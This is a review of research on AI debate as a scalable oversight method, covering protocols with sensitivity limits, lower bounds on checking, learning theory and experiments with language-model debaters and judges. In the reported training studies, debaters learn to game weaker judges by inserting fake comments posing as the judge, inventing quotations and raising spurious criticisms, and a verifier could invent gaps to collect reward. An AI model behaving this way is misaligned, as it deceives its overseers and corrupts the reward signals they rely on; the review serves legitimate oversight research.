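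Training ran for up to 100 iterations, with three debates per question. At each iteration, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to lower its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one). An estimator that always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Every fifth iteration, they trained the prover by reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for finding subclaims where the estimator was wrong and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct answers, and penalized it for drifting too far from the original model.

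This differs from the theoretical protocol, where Bob's reward is the opposite of Alice's and only the last claim needs a verdict. Here the estimator learned from verdicts on the subclaims. That should have made its task easier, but it also meant the experiment couldn't show whether the protocol saves any judging.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated throughout, with at most a slight improvement early on, and its accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly moved away from that of the original model. Guan and Hou compare these results with what the theory assumes:

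| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| The estimator's probabilities become accurate | Large fluctuations and no consistent improvement |
| Subclaims support the claim above them | Subclaims drifted away from the original claim |
| The prover learns to exploit the estimator's mistakes | Almost no change in behaviour, and rewards near or below zero |
| Verdicts on the final claims are reliable | Noisy rewards, only weakly related to correctness |

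Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator had the whole passage but gave probabilities near 50 percent at every level. The eight-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 iterations.

Guan and Hou conclude that a game can have an honest equilibrium that ordinary training doesn't reach. They report two failures, uninformative play and exploiting the estimator. Uninformative play fits the measurements better, because a prover that barely changed can't have learned to exploit the estimator much.

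They also argue that the failure was structural rather than a matter of scale, yet they list small models, limited computing power and shallow trees among its likely causes. The experiment can't separate these explanations. They describe two comparison systems, a single model that answers directly and an ordinary two-sided debate, but give no results for either. They also don't report how often the trained system chose the right option.

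The experiment did not test obfuscation either, since it included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. Guan and Hou suggest starting with claims that a program can check, and training the estimator on a fixed collection of coherent subclaims until its probabilities are accurate. Researchers could then train both models together and add deep trees with hidden flaws only once that training is stable.

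## Ruling out arguments that hang on a single detail

In prover-estimator debate, Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't exploit, and nobody knows whether training will find them. In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a protocol in which Bob can calculate his moves instead, without knowing which of Alice's subclaims is false or whether any of them is. The drawback is that Alice loses if a few small errors could overturn her argument, even if it contains no errors.

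A debate has four steps:

1. Alice answers the question, splits her answer into *q* subclaims, and says whether each one is true or false. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand must turn these values into her answer.
2. Bob calculates a number *ρ*, which measures how sensitive the split is to errors. If *ρ* is above a fixed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and Alice splits that subclaim in turn.
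4. After *d* splits, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if she gave it the right value.

### Sixty-six papers or fifty

Suppose an AI agent doing social science research relies on a statistical assumption, which Alice defends. The agreed rule is that the assumption is justified if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of them meet both conditions.

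If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 are lies. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of choosing a lie. The sensitivity *ρ* is the inverse of this chance, 66/17, or about 3.9.

If Alice says only 50 papers support her, one lie is enough to create a false majority. Bob's chance of finding it is one in 50, so *ρ* is 50.

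| Papers that Alice says support her | Fewest lies if she is wrong | *ρ* | Chance of catching her after three such splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | at least 1 in 125,000 |
| 51 | 2 | 25.5 | at least 1 in 16,600 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | at least 1 in 770 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | at least 1 in 59 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | at least 1 in 8 |

With a limit of 4, Alice has to claim at least 66 papers. If the true number is 60, she can't win honestly even though she is right about the assumption.

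### The linear program behind *ρ*

For other rules, Bob finds *ρ* by solving a linear program, which means maximizing or minimizing a sum subject to limits on other sums. The quantity is called fractional block sensitivity and comes from the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask to evaluate a function.

A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims whose values, if all of them were reversed, would reverse the verdict on the main claim. In the example, any 17 of the 66 papers form one. Each sensitive block *B* gets a weight $w_B$ of at least zero, and *ρ* is the largest possible total:

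$$\rho=\max \sum_B w_B \quad\text{where}\quad \sum_{B \ni i} w_B \le 1 \ \text{ for every subclaim } i.$$

Under the constraint, the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1. A liar could choose a block at random in proportion to these weights and lie about everything in it. Each subclaim would then be false with probability at most $1/\rho$, so when $\rho$ is larger, she can lie with a smaller chance that any particular subclaim is false.

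We can arrange the 66 papers in a circle and treat every run of 17 consecutive papers as a block with weight 1/17. There are 66 blocks, and each paper is in 17 of them, so the weights of the blocks containing it add up to 1. The total weight of all the blocks is 66/17.

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each subclaim *i* a weight $t_i$ of at least zero and looks for the smallest total:

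$$\rho=\min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{where}\quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B.$$

Bob picks subclaim *i* with probability $t_i/\rho$. In the example, each of the 66 papers has a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 have zero weight.

These weights work whichever subclaims Alice misreports. If her main claim is false, the misreported subclaims must form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would reverse the verdict. Every such block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of *ρ*, so Bob picks a misreported subclaim with probability at least $1/\rho$. The same reasoning applies to the subclaim he picks and at each level below it, so a false claim reaches the human judge with probability at least $1/\rho^d$.

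Bob's weights are often unequal. Suppose a bridge is safe if its design allows for the load and at least two of three inspectors pass the beams. Alice says that all four statements are true. She could change the verdict by lying about the design alone, but otherwise she would have to lie about at least two inspections. The dual gives the design a weight of 1 and each inspection a weight of 1/2, so *ρ* is 2.5. Bob checks the design 40 percent of the time and each inspection 20 percent of the time. He catches either kind of lie at least 40 percent of the time. With equal weights, he would catch a lie about the design alone only 25 percent of the time.

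If Alice instead says that the bridge is unsafe because the design can't take the load, *ρ* is 1 and Bob always checks the design. So an argument that depends on one refutation passes the test, but one that needs 50 subclaims to hold fails it.

Papers are easy to handle because the rule treats them all alike. An irregular rule over 99 subclaims could have an enormous number of sensitive blocks, so the method suits splits that have few subclaims or follow a simple rule.

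### Three levels of 99

Suppose each paper's soundness depends in the same way on 99 checks, and each check on 99 smaller ones. The tree has $99^3 = 970{,}299$ leaves. Judging them all at a minute each would take about eight working years.

With a limit of 4, Bob catches a false answer in at least one of every $4^3 = 64$ debates on average. After 190 debates, he has about a 95 percent chance of having caught it at least once. Each debate needs one human verdict, so judging all 190 takes about three hours. If Alice is honest and has a suitable tree, she never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer.

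Comparing the new protocol with a search of all 970,299 leaves overstates how much work it saves, because proving Alice right would take only 50 true subclaims at each split, or 125,000 leaves. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one verdict, but the debaters would have to work through the full tree. In the new protocol, Alice gives values to only 297 subclaims in each debate, or at most 56,430 across all 190 debates.

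Most of the saving comes from the majority rule rather than from Bob's weights. If Bob picked each of the 99 subclaims with equal probability, he would still catch a lie at least once in 198 debates, because Alice needs so many lies at each level. When a claim needs all of its subclaims to be true, *ρ* equals *q*, so $\rho^d$ is no smaller than the full tree.

### Rewards when most lies succeed

If Alice spreads her lies as thinly as possible, she wins up to 63 debates out of 64. If training rewarded her for each win, she could get 98 percent as much reward for a false answer as for a true one, so training would have to detect a small difference in reward to favour honesty.

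The reasoning in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* implies that if Bob picked branches at random, he would need nearly a million debates on average to catch one hidden flaw in the tree above. Running 64 debates would take a lot of resources but is possible.

Errors by the judge weaken the signal further. If the judge wrongly ruled against Alice in 1 percent of debates, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 190 debates about 85 percent of the time, so one loss would no longer prove her answer false. Developers would have to distinguish a loss rate of 1 percent for honest answers from about 2.5 percent for false ones, which takes roughly 750 debates per answer to do with 95 percent reliability.

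Alice may also know the right answer but have only a fragile argument for it. She fails the sensitivity test every time if she defends that answer honestly, but she might win 63 times out of 64 if she defends the wrong answer with a sturdy-looking set of false subclaims. Designers could reward her only for surviving all 190 debates, which cuts her chance of winning with the wrong answer to about 5 percent but uses 190 debates to produce one reward. They could also let her decline to answer as an alternative to lying.

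### A guarantee for each question

The new protocol handles the same problems as prover-estimator debate, because the corrected definition of stability is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity. The first version of *Avoiding Obfuscation* had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision includes the proof of the equivalence.

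For these problems, Li and colleagues strengthen the guarantee so that it covers each question separately, whereas Bob's probabilities limited only Alice's average reward. If five out of 100 software changes have hidden bugs, Bob has at least a $1/\rho^d$ chance of exposing the bug in each debate about one of those five. Developers can raise that chance by paying for repeated debates, as high as their budget allows.

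Bob's strategy also no longer depends on Alice's. He solves the linear program for whatever split she offers, so she gains nothing by changing how she lies. The paper describes honesty as a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. This is exactly true for Alice if she has a suitable tree, since honesty then always wins. For Bob it is only approximately true, once he has enough debates to win almost every time. In a single debate, if Bob happened to know which paper Alice had misreported, he would do better to pick it directly.

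Li and colleagues report no experiments on whether this makes training easier. The gain in Bob's computation is clearer. The earlier theorem allowed his strategy to grow with $2^{3q}$, which is about $10^{89}$ for 99 subclaims. In the new protocol, he solves one linear program at each split.

### The lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no other protocol could do much better. They combine an honest Bob and the judge into one checker, who sees Alice's whole tree, can question her as much as they like, and looks up *m* human judgements. If every split has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*, a checker who is right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ whatever the human judgements are needs

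$$m \ge (1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d.$$

For *ρ* = 4, three levels and 95 percent accuracy, the minimum is 58 judgements. The protocol uses 190 debates, about three times as many, and both numbers grow in proportion to $\rho^d$.

The proof compares two possible worlds. In the example of Alice's papers, everything she says is true in the first world, and her case rests on $66^3 = 287{,}496$ leaves. In the second, 17 of her papers are unsound, each because 17 checks fail, and each check fails because 17 leaves are false. The worlds differ in only $17^3 = 4{,}913$ leaves, but her main claim is false in the second. Alice says the same things in both, so the checker can tell them apart only by looking up one of the leaves that differ. Whichever leaves the checker tends to look up, there is a version of the second world with most of its false leaves elsewhere.

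The bound counts both the judgements Bob predicts and those a person makes. It therefore limits the total work of checking, and doesn't rule out debates that need only one human verdict, such as doubly-efficient debate. Likewise, the judge in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work needs to read only about $\log n$ bits because the debaters have unlimited computation and have already found the error.

The theorem also assumes that every leaf contains a different question. If all the leaves contained the same question, a single answer would resolve them all. The theorem applies to a fixed tree, so a different argument for the same conclusion might have a lower sensitivity and take less work to check.

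### Opening the black box

The proof's most important assumption is that human judgement is a black box that answers one question at a time. Any pattern of answers is possible, so one answer gives no information about another. Real judgements have more structure. A reviewer who rejects one paper because it has no control group will probably reject others for the same reason, and a checker who knew this could learn about many leaves from one.

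Li and colleagues suggest two ways past the bound. First, a protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or exploit the limits of what Alice can compute. Their Bob only needs to understand how the argument fits together. Second, a protocol might look inside the box, as the best-known proofs with a single untrusted prover do by rewriting a computation as statements about polynomials. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement, because one would have to "read the code" that produces it.

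Chen and colleagues show how much such structure could help. They consider judgements whose answers follow a polynomial of low degree, over a number system with far more elements than the degree. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The prover commits to two polynomials. *G* encodes all the questions in the computation, and *F* encodes the answers.
2. The prover shows that the computation gives the claimed result with those questions and answers.
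3. The checker picks a random point *u* and asks for $G(u)$ and $F(u)$.
4. The checker looks up the true answer to $G(u)$ and compares it with $F(u)$.

Two different polynomials of degree at most *D* agree at no more than *D* points. If the degree is 1,000 and there are a million points to choose from, even one false answer makes *F* wrong at at least 99.9 percent of them. A single look-up is therefore nearly always enough to reveal the error, even if the conclusion needs every answer to be right. The protocol's security depends on cryptography and on limits to the prover's computing power.

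The random point usually doesn't correspond to any real question, so something has to supply an answer there. A formula can do this for a database, but a person has no opinion about such points. Chen and colleagues hope for similar results for judgements that a simple machine-learning model could learn, which might describe people more realistically.

Li and colleagues' other main result applies to programs whose output stays the same when a small share of answers are wrong. It keeps the black box but doesn't need Bob. They show that this robustness implies a low fractional block sensitivity, with equal weights on every answer. In the three-level example, a 95 percent chance of catching a lie would require about 590 verdicts on leaves chosen uniformly at random, because as few as 0.5 percent of the leaves could be false. The prover would also have to do the whole computation, while in debate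 Alice expands only the parts that Bob picks.

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) reduced the work that the single-prover approach requires. Their checker saves the AI model's state, asks it one question about its argument, restores the saved state and asks another. The restored state has no record of the first question, so the model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first. Its answers are therefore as fixed as those in a long written proof, but the checker reads only a few symbols. The method fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the checker doesn't reset.

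One test of the method used a digit classifier like the judge in the 2018 pixel experiment. The program took a majority vote over the classifier's verdicts on between 256 and 67 million six-pixel views of one image. At every size, the checker needed a median of 74 to 80 verdicts, with less than a one in a trillion chance of accepting a false result. That number hardly changed as the number of views grew because it depends on how decisive the vote is. In the median case, about 30 percent of the verdicts would have to change to reverse the result.

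Guan and colleagues selected images where at least an eighth of the verdicts could change without affecting the outcome. The experiment therefore measures how much work checking takes when the result is robust, not how often results are robust. The prover took about 60 times as long as running the largest programs directly, although that factor would shrink if each verdict took a long time to produce.

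### Sensitivity in real arguments

Li and colleagues consider the limit on sensitivity natural, because people should distrust a conclusion that depends on many uncertain judgements all being right. The example of the 99 papers supports this. Suppose reviewers misjudge each paper 5 percent of the time, independently. If 50 of the papers really support the assumption, the reviewers will find a majority only about 58 percent of the time. If 66 do, they will almost never miss it. So when the papers split 50 to 49, the sensitivity test rejects an argument that the reviewers could hardly have confirmed anyway.

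Ruling out arguments that hang on a single detail is less reasonable when individual steps are very reliable. A proof of 50 steps has a sensitivity of 50, even if a competent reader would misjudge only one step in a million. The new protocol would reject the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew, along with the obfuscated ones.

Many arguments fall between these cases. According to UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, most practical computations probably have at least one unstable point. For example, a debater might first explain what the question means and then offer several pieces of evidence that are all useless if the explanation is wrong.

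A single detail on which the whole argument depends raises the sensitivity, *ρ*, by a limited amount. If the case for the statistical assumption also depends on Alice having understood the question correctly, the dual gives that requirement a weight of 1, and *ρ* rises from 3.9 to 4.9. The designers would then have to raise their limit from 4 to 5, which lowers the guaranteed catch rate over three levels from one in 64 to one in 125. Ten such requirements would raise *ρ* to about 14 and lower the catch rate to roughly one in 2,700.

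Redundancy could make some arguments less sensitive to a single detail. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people, and UK AISI asks for theorems about when such methods work for arguments in ordinary language. The errors have to be largely independent, as with the repeated tests in prover-estimator debate.

The rule that combines the subclaims can also be wrong. Alice chooses the split, and she could list 99 papers that favour her and leave out the rest. If her values for all 99 were correct, Bob would find no lie. The theorem excludes this by assuming that the agreed rule rejects any split that doesn't settle the question. People would still have to notice that the list is incomplete.

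Nobody has yet measured how sensitive ordinary arguments are. Chen and colleagues say it is an open question which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for their method. Researchers could start by taking finished research reports, writing down how each conclusion depends on its evidence, and solving the linear program for each step.

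## Training language models to debate

Li and colleagues give Bob an exact strategy, which is to solve a linear program and then pick a subclaim. A language model instead learns to debate by arguing many times and adjusting to the verdicts. The theorems described so far cover only what happens once both debaters play well.

### Choosing among 10<sup>301</sup> statements

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied whether debaters can learn to play well when they can try only a tiny share of the possible statements during training. They model a debate as a game in which each player picks one of $N=2^n$ statements, where *n* may be in the hundreds or thousands. For *n* = 1,000, *N* is about $10^{301}$.

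The measure of learning is *regret*, which is how much more a player would have scored over *T* debates by making the single best statement every time. In a zero-sum game, if the average regret per debate shrinks towards zero for both players, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

Players in this model can consult an *oracle*, which represents a capable AI system and finds the best reply to everything the opponent has said so far. If the oracle always returns the exact best reply, no efficient method can avoid regret on the order of $\sqrt N$. Adding random noise to the scores before the oracle chooses solves this problem. Total regret then grows no faster than a constant times $\sqrt{T\ln N}$, as Kalai and Vempala showed in 2005. The new algorithm in the 2023 paper extends this result to a stricter kind of regret, which matters in games that aren't zero-sum. With $2^{1000}$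 statements and scores between 0 and 1, it takes roughly 70,000 debates to bring average regret down to 0.1, ignoring the constant.

So the number of possible statements need not prevent learning. But the model leaves out much of the difficulty because it assumes that debaters can find the best reply, which is what they have to learn to do. KataGo missed replies that an amateur would have seen, even after extensive self-play.

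The paper also includes a small experiment in which GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 reading-comprehension questions. Debates lasted up to five rounds, and the judge couldn't see the text. The debaters were prompted, with no training, and didn't use subclaims. When the researchers added noise to the judge's feedback and also made the debaters choose their words more randomly, the share of correct verdicts rose (p = 0.045 on a one-sided test), partly because the judge abstained less often. This is weak support for the theory, because only this variant of the three tried reached significance, and because the noise affected single debates, whereas the theorem is about learning over thousands of them.

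### Learning from verdicts alone

The oracle knows how the judge would score any exchange. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, drop this assumption. Their debaters start with a list of possible judges, one of which is the real one, and learn from its verdicts over many rounds:

1. A question arrives, and Alice answers yes or no.
2. Alice and Bob take turns making a fixed number of arguments.
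3. The judge reads the transcript and says which answer it supports.
4. The debaters see this verdict, but nobody tells them the right answer.

The right answer is the one that Alice can defend against every reply, as in the PSPACE theorem. The judge may still favour the wrong answer in a single debate, because Alice can defend a right answer badly or Bob can miss a winning reply to a wrong one. Lechner and colleagues count how often Alice gives a wrong answer.

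In the first example, the same question comes up in every round. Alice has two possible arguments. One leads the judge to the right answer whatever Bob says, while after the other, weak argument, the judge agrees with Bob. Alice keeps the same answer and argument for as long as she wins. She has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If she does, and Bob always agrees with her, she wins with the wrong answer forever. Bob would expose the error at once if he always contradicted her.

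If designers measure Bob by the most debates he could lose, agreeing with Alice is no worse than contradicting her, because an Alice who made no mistakes would always beat him even if he contradicted her. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the losses Bob could have avoided. By that standard, he has to contradict Alice, and she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. Ordinary training is less prone to this problem than the example suggests, because it rewards Bob for the debates he actually wins, which gives him a reason to contradict her.

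Another example compares opposed debaters with cooperating ones. One question may come up repeatedly, and the judge gets it right whatever the debaters say. The right answer to every other question is "no", but only one of Alice's two arguments for it works, and she can't tell which. If every question is new and of this second kind, Alice loses half her debates to a good Bob even if she always answers correctly, and no strategy guarantees her a better result.

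Suppose Alice now answers the repeated question by tossing a coin each time. She loses half of those debates too, which is no worse than her unavoidable worst case. Her strategy therefore counts as optimal, although she answers wrongly in half of all rounds and never improves. Cooperating debaters, who try to minimise wrong answers, learn from the first verdict and make at most one mistake.

Lechner and colleagues write in their introduction that learning can be impossible for opposed debaters in such cases. They prove only that debaters can meet their standard for good play without ever learning. If Alice remembered the first verdict, she would also meet that standard and would make at most one mistake.

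The results on faulty judges are more worrying. Suppose the right answer is yes if any of 40 arguments convinces the judge, and no otherwise. The two debaters can each test one argument per debate, so 20 debates settle the question. If they alternate between answering yes and no until then, they make ten mistakes. Now suppose the judge wrongly rejects the winning argument the first five times it comes up. The debaters then have to try each argument six times to rule it out, and any strategy makes at least about 50 mistakes on average over 200 debates. Wrong verdicts in at most 2.5 percent of the debates therefore lead to wrong answers in at least about 25 percent of them.

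In general, *k* wrong verdicts can force on the order of *dk* mistakes, where *d* is the number of mistakes the best cooperating debaters might make with a perfect judge. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each guess, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes, plus smaller terms. Lechner and colleagues also give a method that runs 4*k* copies of the best learner and takes a majority vote, making at most 16*dk* mistakes on average.

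The errors in the lower bound fall where they do the most harm, but random errors can also be damaging. In another of the paper's examples, misleading verdicts in a randomly chosen third of the rounds leave the debaters with no information about the answer. Both results concern cooperating debaters who begin with only a list of possible judges. A language model knows much more than that before it starts to debate, so the theory can't be used to predict how badly a few wrong verdicts would affect its training.

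### Debates about a text the judge can't see

Early experiments on debate used reading comprehension, often with the QuALITY questions that Guan and Hou later chose. In the first experiments, people debated for one or two turns, and the judges' accuracy did not improve significantly. Later studies had more success. In one, described in Michael's (2024) review talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, researchers hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The judge had not read the story, but the debaters could show verified quotations from it.

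The team compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. The debates had no fixed length. Judges were significantly more accurate after debates than after consultancies, and they had a better sense of when they might be wrong.

In 2024, Khan and colleagues found the same advantage with prompted language models. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultants got better at winning, but Michael notes that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time. Arnesen and colleagues then used a better-calibrated judge and trained a Llama model to debate by self-play. Debate was the only method they tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried tasks without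 a hidden text, using a weaker model as judge, and had much less success.

The debaters in these studies argued about whole answers and did not split them into subclaims. A judge who hasn't read a story naturally benefits from seeing the right passage, but this doesn't show that debate helps a judge check an argument they can already read in full. Michael also pointed out that the studies made the supervisor more accurate, while the aim is to train a more accurate model.

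### One critique of a visible answer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a May 2026 test of whether debate produces better labels for use as training rewards. The judge could see the whole problem and the whole proposed solution. Alice wrote a solution, and Bob said whether he agreed with it. Each then gave two speeches, written simultaneously, and the judge labeled the solution right or wrong. The researchers prompted the models without training them, and the debates did not descend into subclaims.

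The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The main comparison was a form of consultancy in which Alice defends her own solution and Bob does not take part. This is a fairer comparison than the earlier kind of consultancy because Alice never has to defend an answer she was assigned. In two other conditions, judges saw either the solution alone or the solution and Bob's first statement.

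The judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly, even if most of the solutions are right.

| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |
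| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

Debate helped three of the five pairs, and the small differences in the other two could easily be due to chance. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected right solutions about as often as before. This is useful for training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it. To check whether extra computation alone explained the gain, the researchers also gave the judge two independent consultants on the code problems, but the judge still did worse than with debate.

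In the three successful pairs, Bob was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the solution. In the other two, he had almost no advantage. The judges in the successful pairs also usually worked through the problem themselves. By contrast, a review of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts found that it had done its own checking 67 to 82 percent of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31 percent of the time with one. With a critic, it tended to summarise what Bob said instead. Five pairs are too few to separate these two explanations, since the pairs with a weak Bob also had a passive judge.

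Nearly all the benefit came from Bob's first statement. Judges in the successful pairs reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Their scores were within three points of Bob's, so they became about as accurate as Bob. This is good when Bob is trying to be accurate, but training Bob to win creates other incentives.

### Training against a weaker judge

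*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tests debaters trained to win. A team at Google DeepMind trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both roles, Alice and Bob, on competition-style mathematics problems. Alice writes a solution, and Bob writes one critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Some runs add a rebuttal by Alice. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, does not change during training. It votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. The team used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for correct answers.

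| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge by claiming that problems were flawed and by inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob. These fake comments appeared in about 90 percent of her solutions 30 percent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by the 60 percent mark. With a critic, she didn't develop most of these habits. The critic raised peak accuracy by only two points, but it also made training more stable, which is valuable because developers without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

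The team matched versions of each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Bob improved for about the first quarter of training and Alice for about the first 40 percent, after which results were fairly stable. There was no clear sign of the cycles between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared.

Training led to play that the theory would not call honest. One version of Bob's instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward depended entirely on the judge ruling against Alice. He conceded often at first but rarely by the end, when he looked for skipped steps and ambiguities in the problem's wording. The team also tried a weaker judge that had no hidden reasoning and was limited to fewer than 50 words per response. Against that judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. When Alice had a rebuttal,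 she responded with capital letters and accusations.

Alice's solutions still improved. With the weakened judge, adding a rebuttal brought her accuracy close to what it was with the normal judge and one critique. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge.

The rules of this game also removed one of debate's main advantages. Under the 2018 rules, one refuted step would have been enough to decide the debate. Here, the judge rules on Alice's final answer, which can be right even if her reasoning is faulty, so a judge who accepts that Bob has found an error still has to work out the answer.

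A separate test bears on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The team used the true answers to train Bob, first to say whether solutions were correct and then to convince the judge of the correct verdict. Bob learned to classify solutions reasonably well but improved only slowly at convincing the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its verdict. Either way, being able to identify a wrong answer doesn't guarantee that Bob can refute it in front of a real judge.

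The paper also describes two related projects from 2026. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a Qwen model and limited reasoning. Alice's accuracy rose, but Bob increasingly misled the judge with spurious criticisms. Gould and colleagues imitated training by generating several statements and keeping the best one. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic this way added little.

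### Human judges and cooperating models

Models stand in for human judges in most of these experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares human and model judges on scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers prompted the debaters rather than training them, and the debates had no subclaims. About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

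People's accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate, which is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. It did not improve after consultancy. The researchers also asked some people a related question after the debate to see whether the correction carried over. Accuracy on that question rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant. Groups did better, with a weighted vote raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

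Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, although the fall may be due to chance. These models already answered most questions correctly, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy than people's.

In 2025, Engels and colleagues used four games, including debate, to study how oversight changes as the gap in skill between the overseer and the overseen model grows. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success fell in every game as the overseen model became stronger.

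Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested whether the two models need to be opponents. They collected 620 difficult questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In the debates, each model defended its first answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, the models spent up to five turns looking for the point on which their disagreement depended, and could change their answers. The researchers prompted the models without training them, and neither version worked down a tree of subclaims. Two weaker models served as judges.

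| What the judge had | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who didn't interact | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Cooperative discussion | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| *The stronger model's first answer* | *64.4%* | *64.9%* | *64.6%* |

Cooperation and two advisers who never saw each other's arguments both beat debate. A judge who ignored the discussion and always followed the stronger model would have beaten all three methods on average. Under the cooperative method, the models ended in agreement at least 96 percent of the time. The judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 such cases tallied, so the result depends mostly on which model gives way to the other.

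Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are generally honest, and say that a dishonest model would threaten either method. Debate's supporters hope it will work even when one side lies, but this experiment doesn't test that. With stronger judges, debate did about three points better.

### Criticising the criticism

The closest thing to debate in large-scale training comes from mathematics. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write proofs, a *verifier* to criticise them, and a *meta-verifier* to check the verifier's criticisms.

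Mathematicians first scored each proof in a sample 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor gaps and 0 if it had fatal errors. The verifier lists the problems in a proof and predicts its score. At first, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians'. But if the correct score was 0.5, the verifier could invent a gap, predict 0.5 and still get the full reward. The researchers therefore had mathematicians also rate the criticisms, and trained the meta-verifier on those ratings. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that the verifier would no longer get the full reward for inventing a gap. The average rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before.

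The proof writer also has to assess its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof, plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. If the proof is worthless, the writer can still get up to 0.24 by saying so, but it gets nothing if it calls the proof perfect.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. The researchers ran the verifier on each new proof several times and used the meta-verifier's votes to decide whether the problems it reported were real. In the last two rounds of training, labels produced this way replaced human scoring entirely. The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

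Li and colleagues describe this as a "debate-like" method. It shares debate's assumption that confirming a flaw is easier than finding one. But the verifier has no opponent to beat and isn't rewarded for condemning a sound proof, whereas Google DeepMind's Bob is. The drawback is that the method needs expert scores to get started, and debate is meant for questions on which such scores don't exist.

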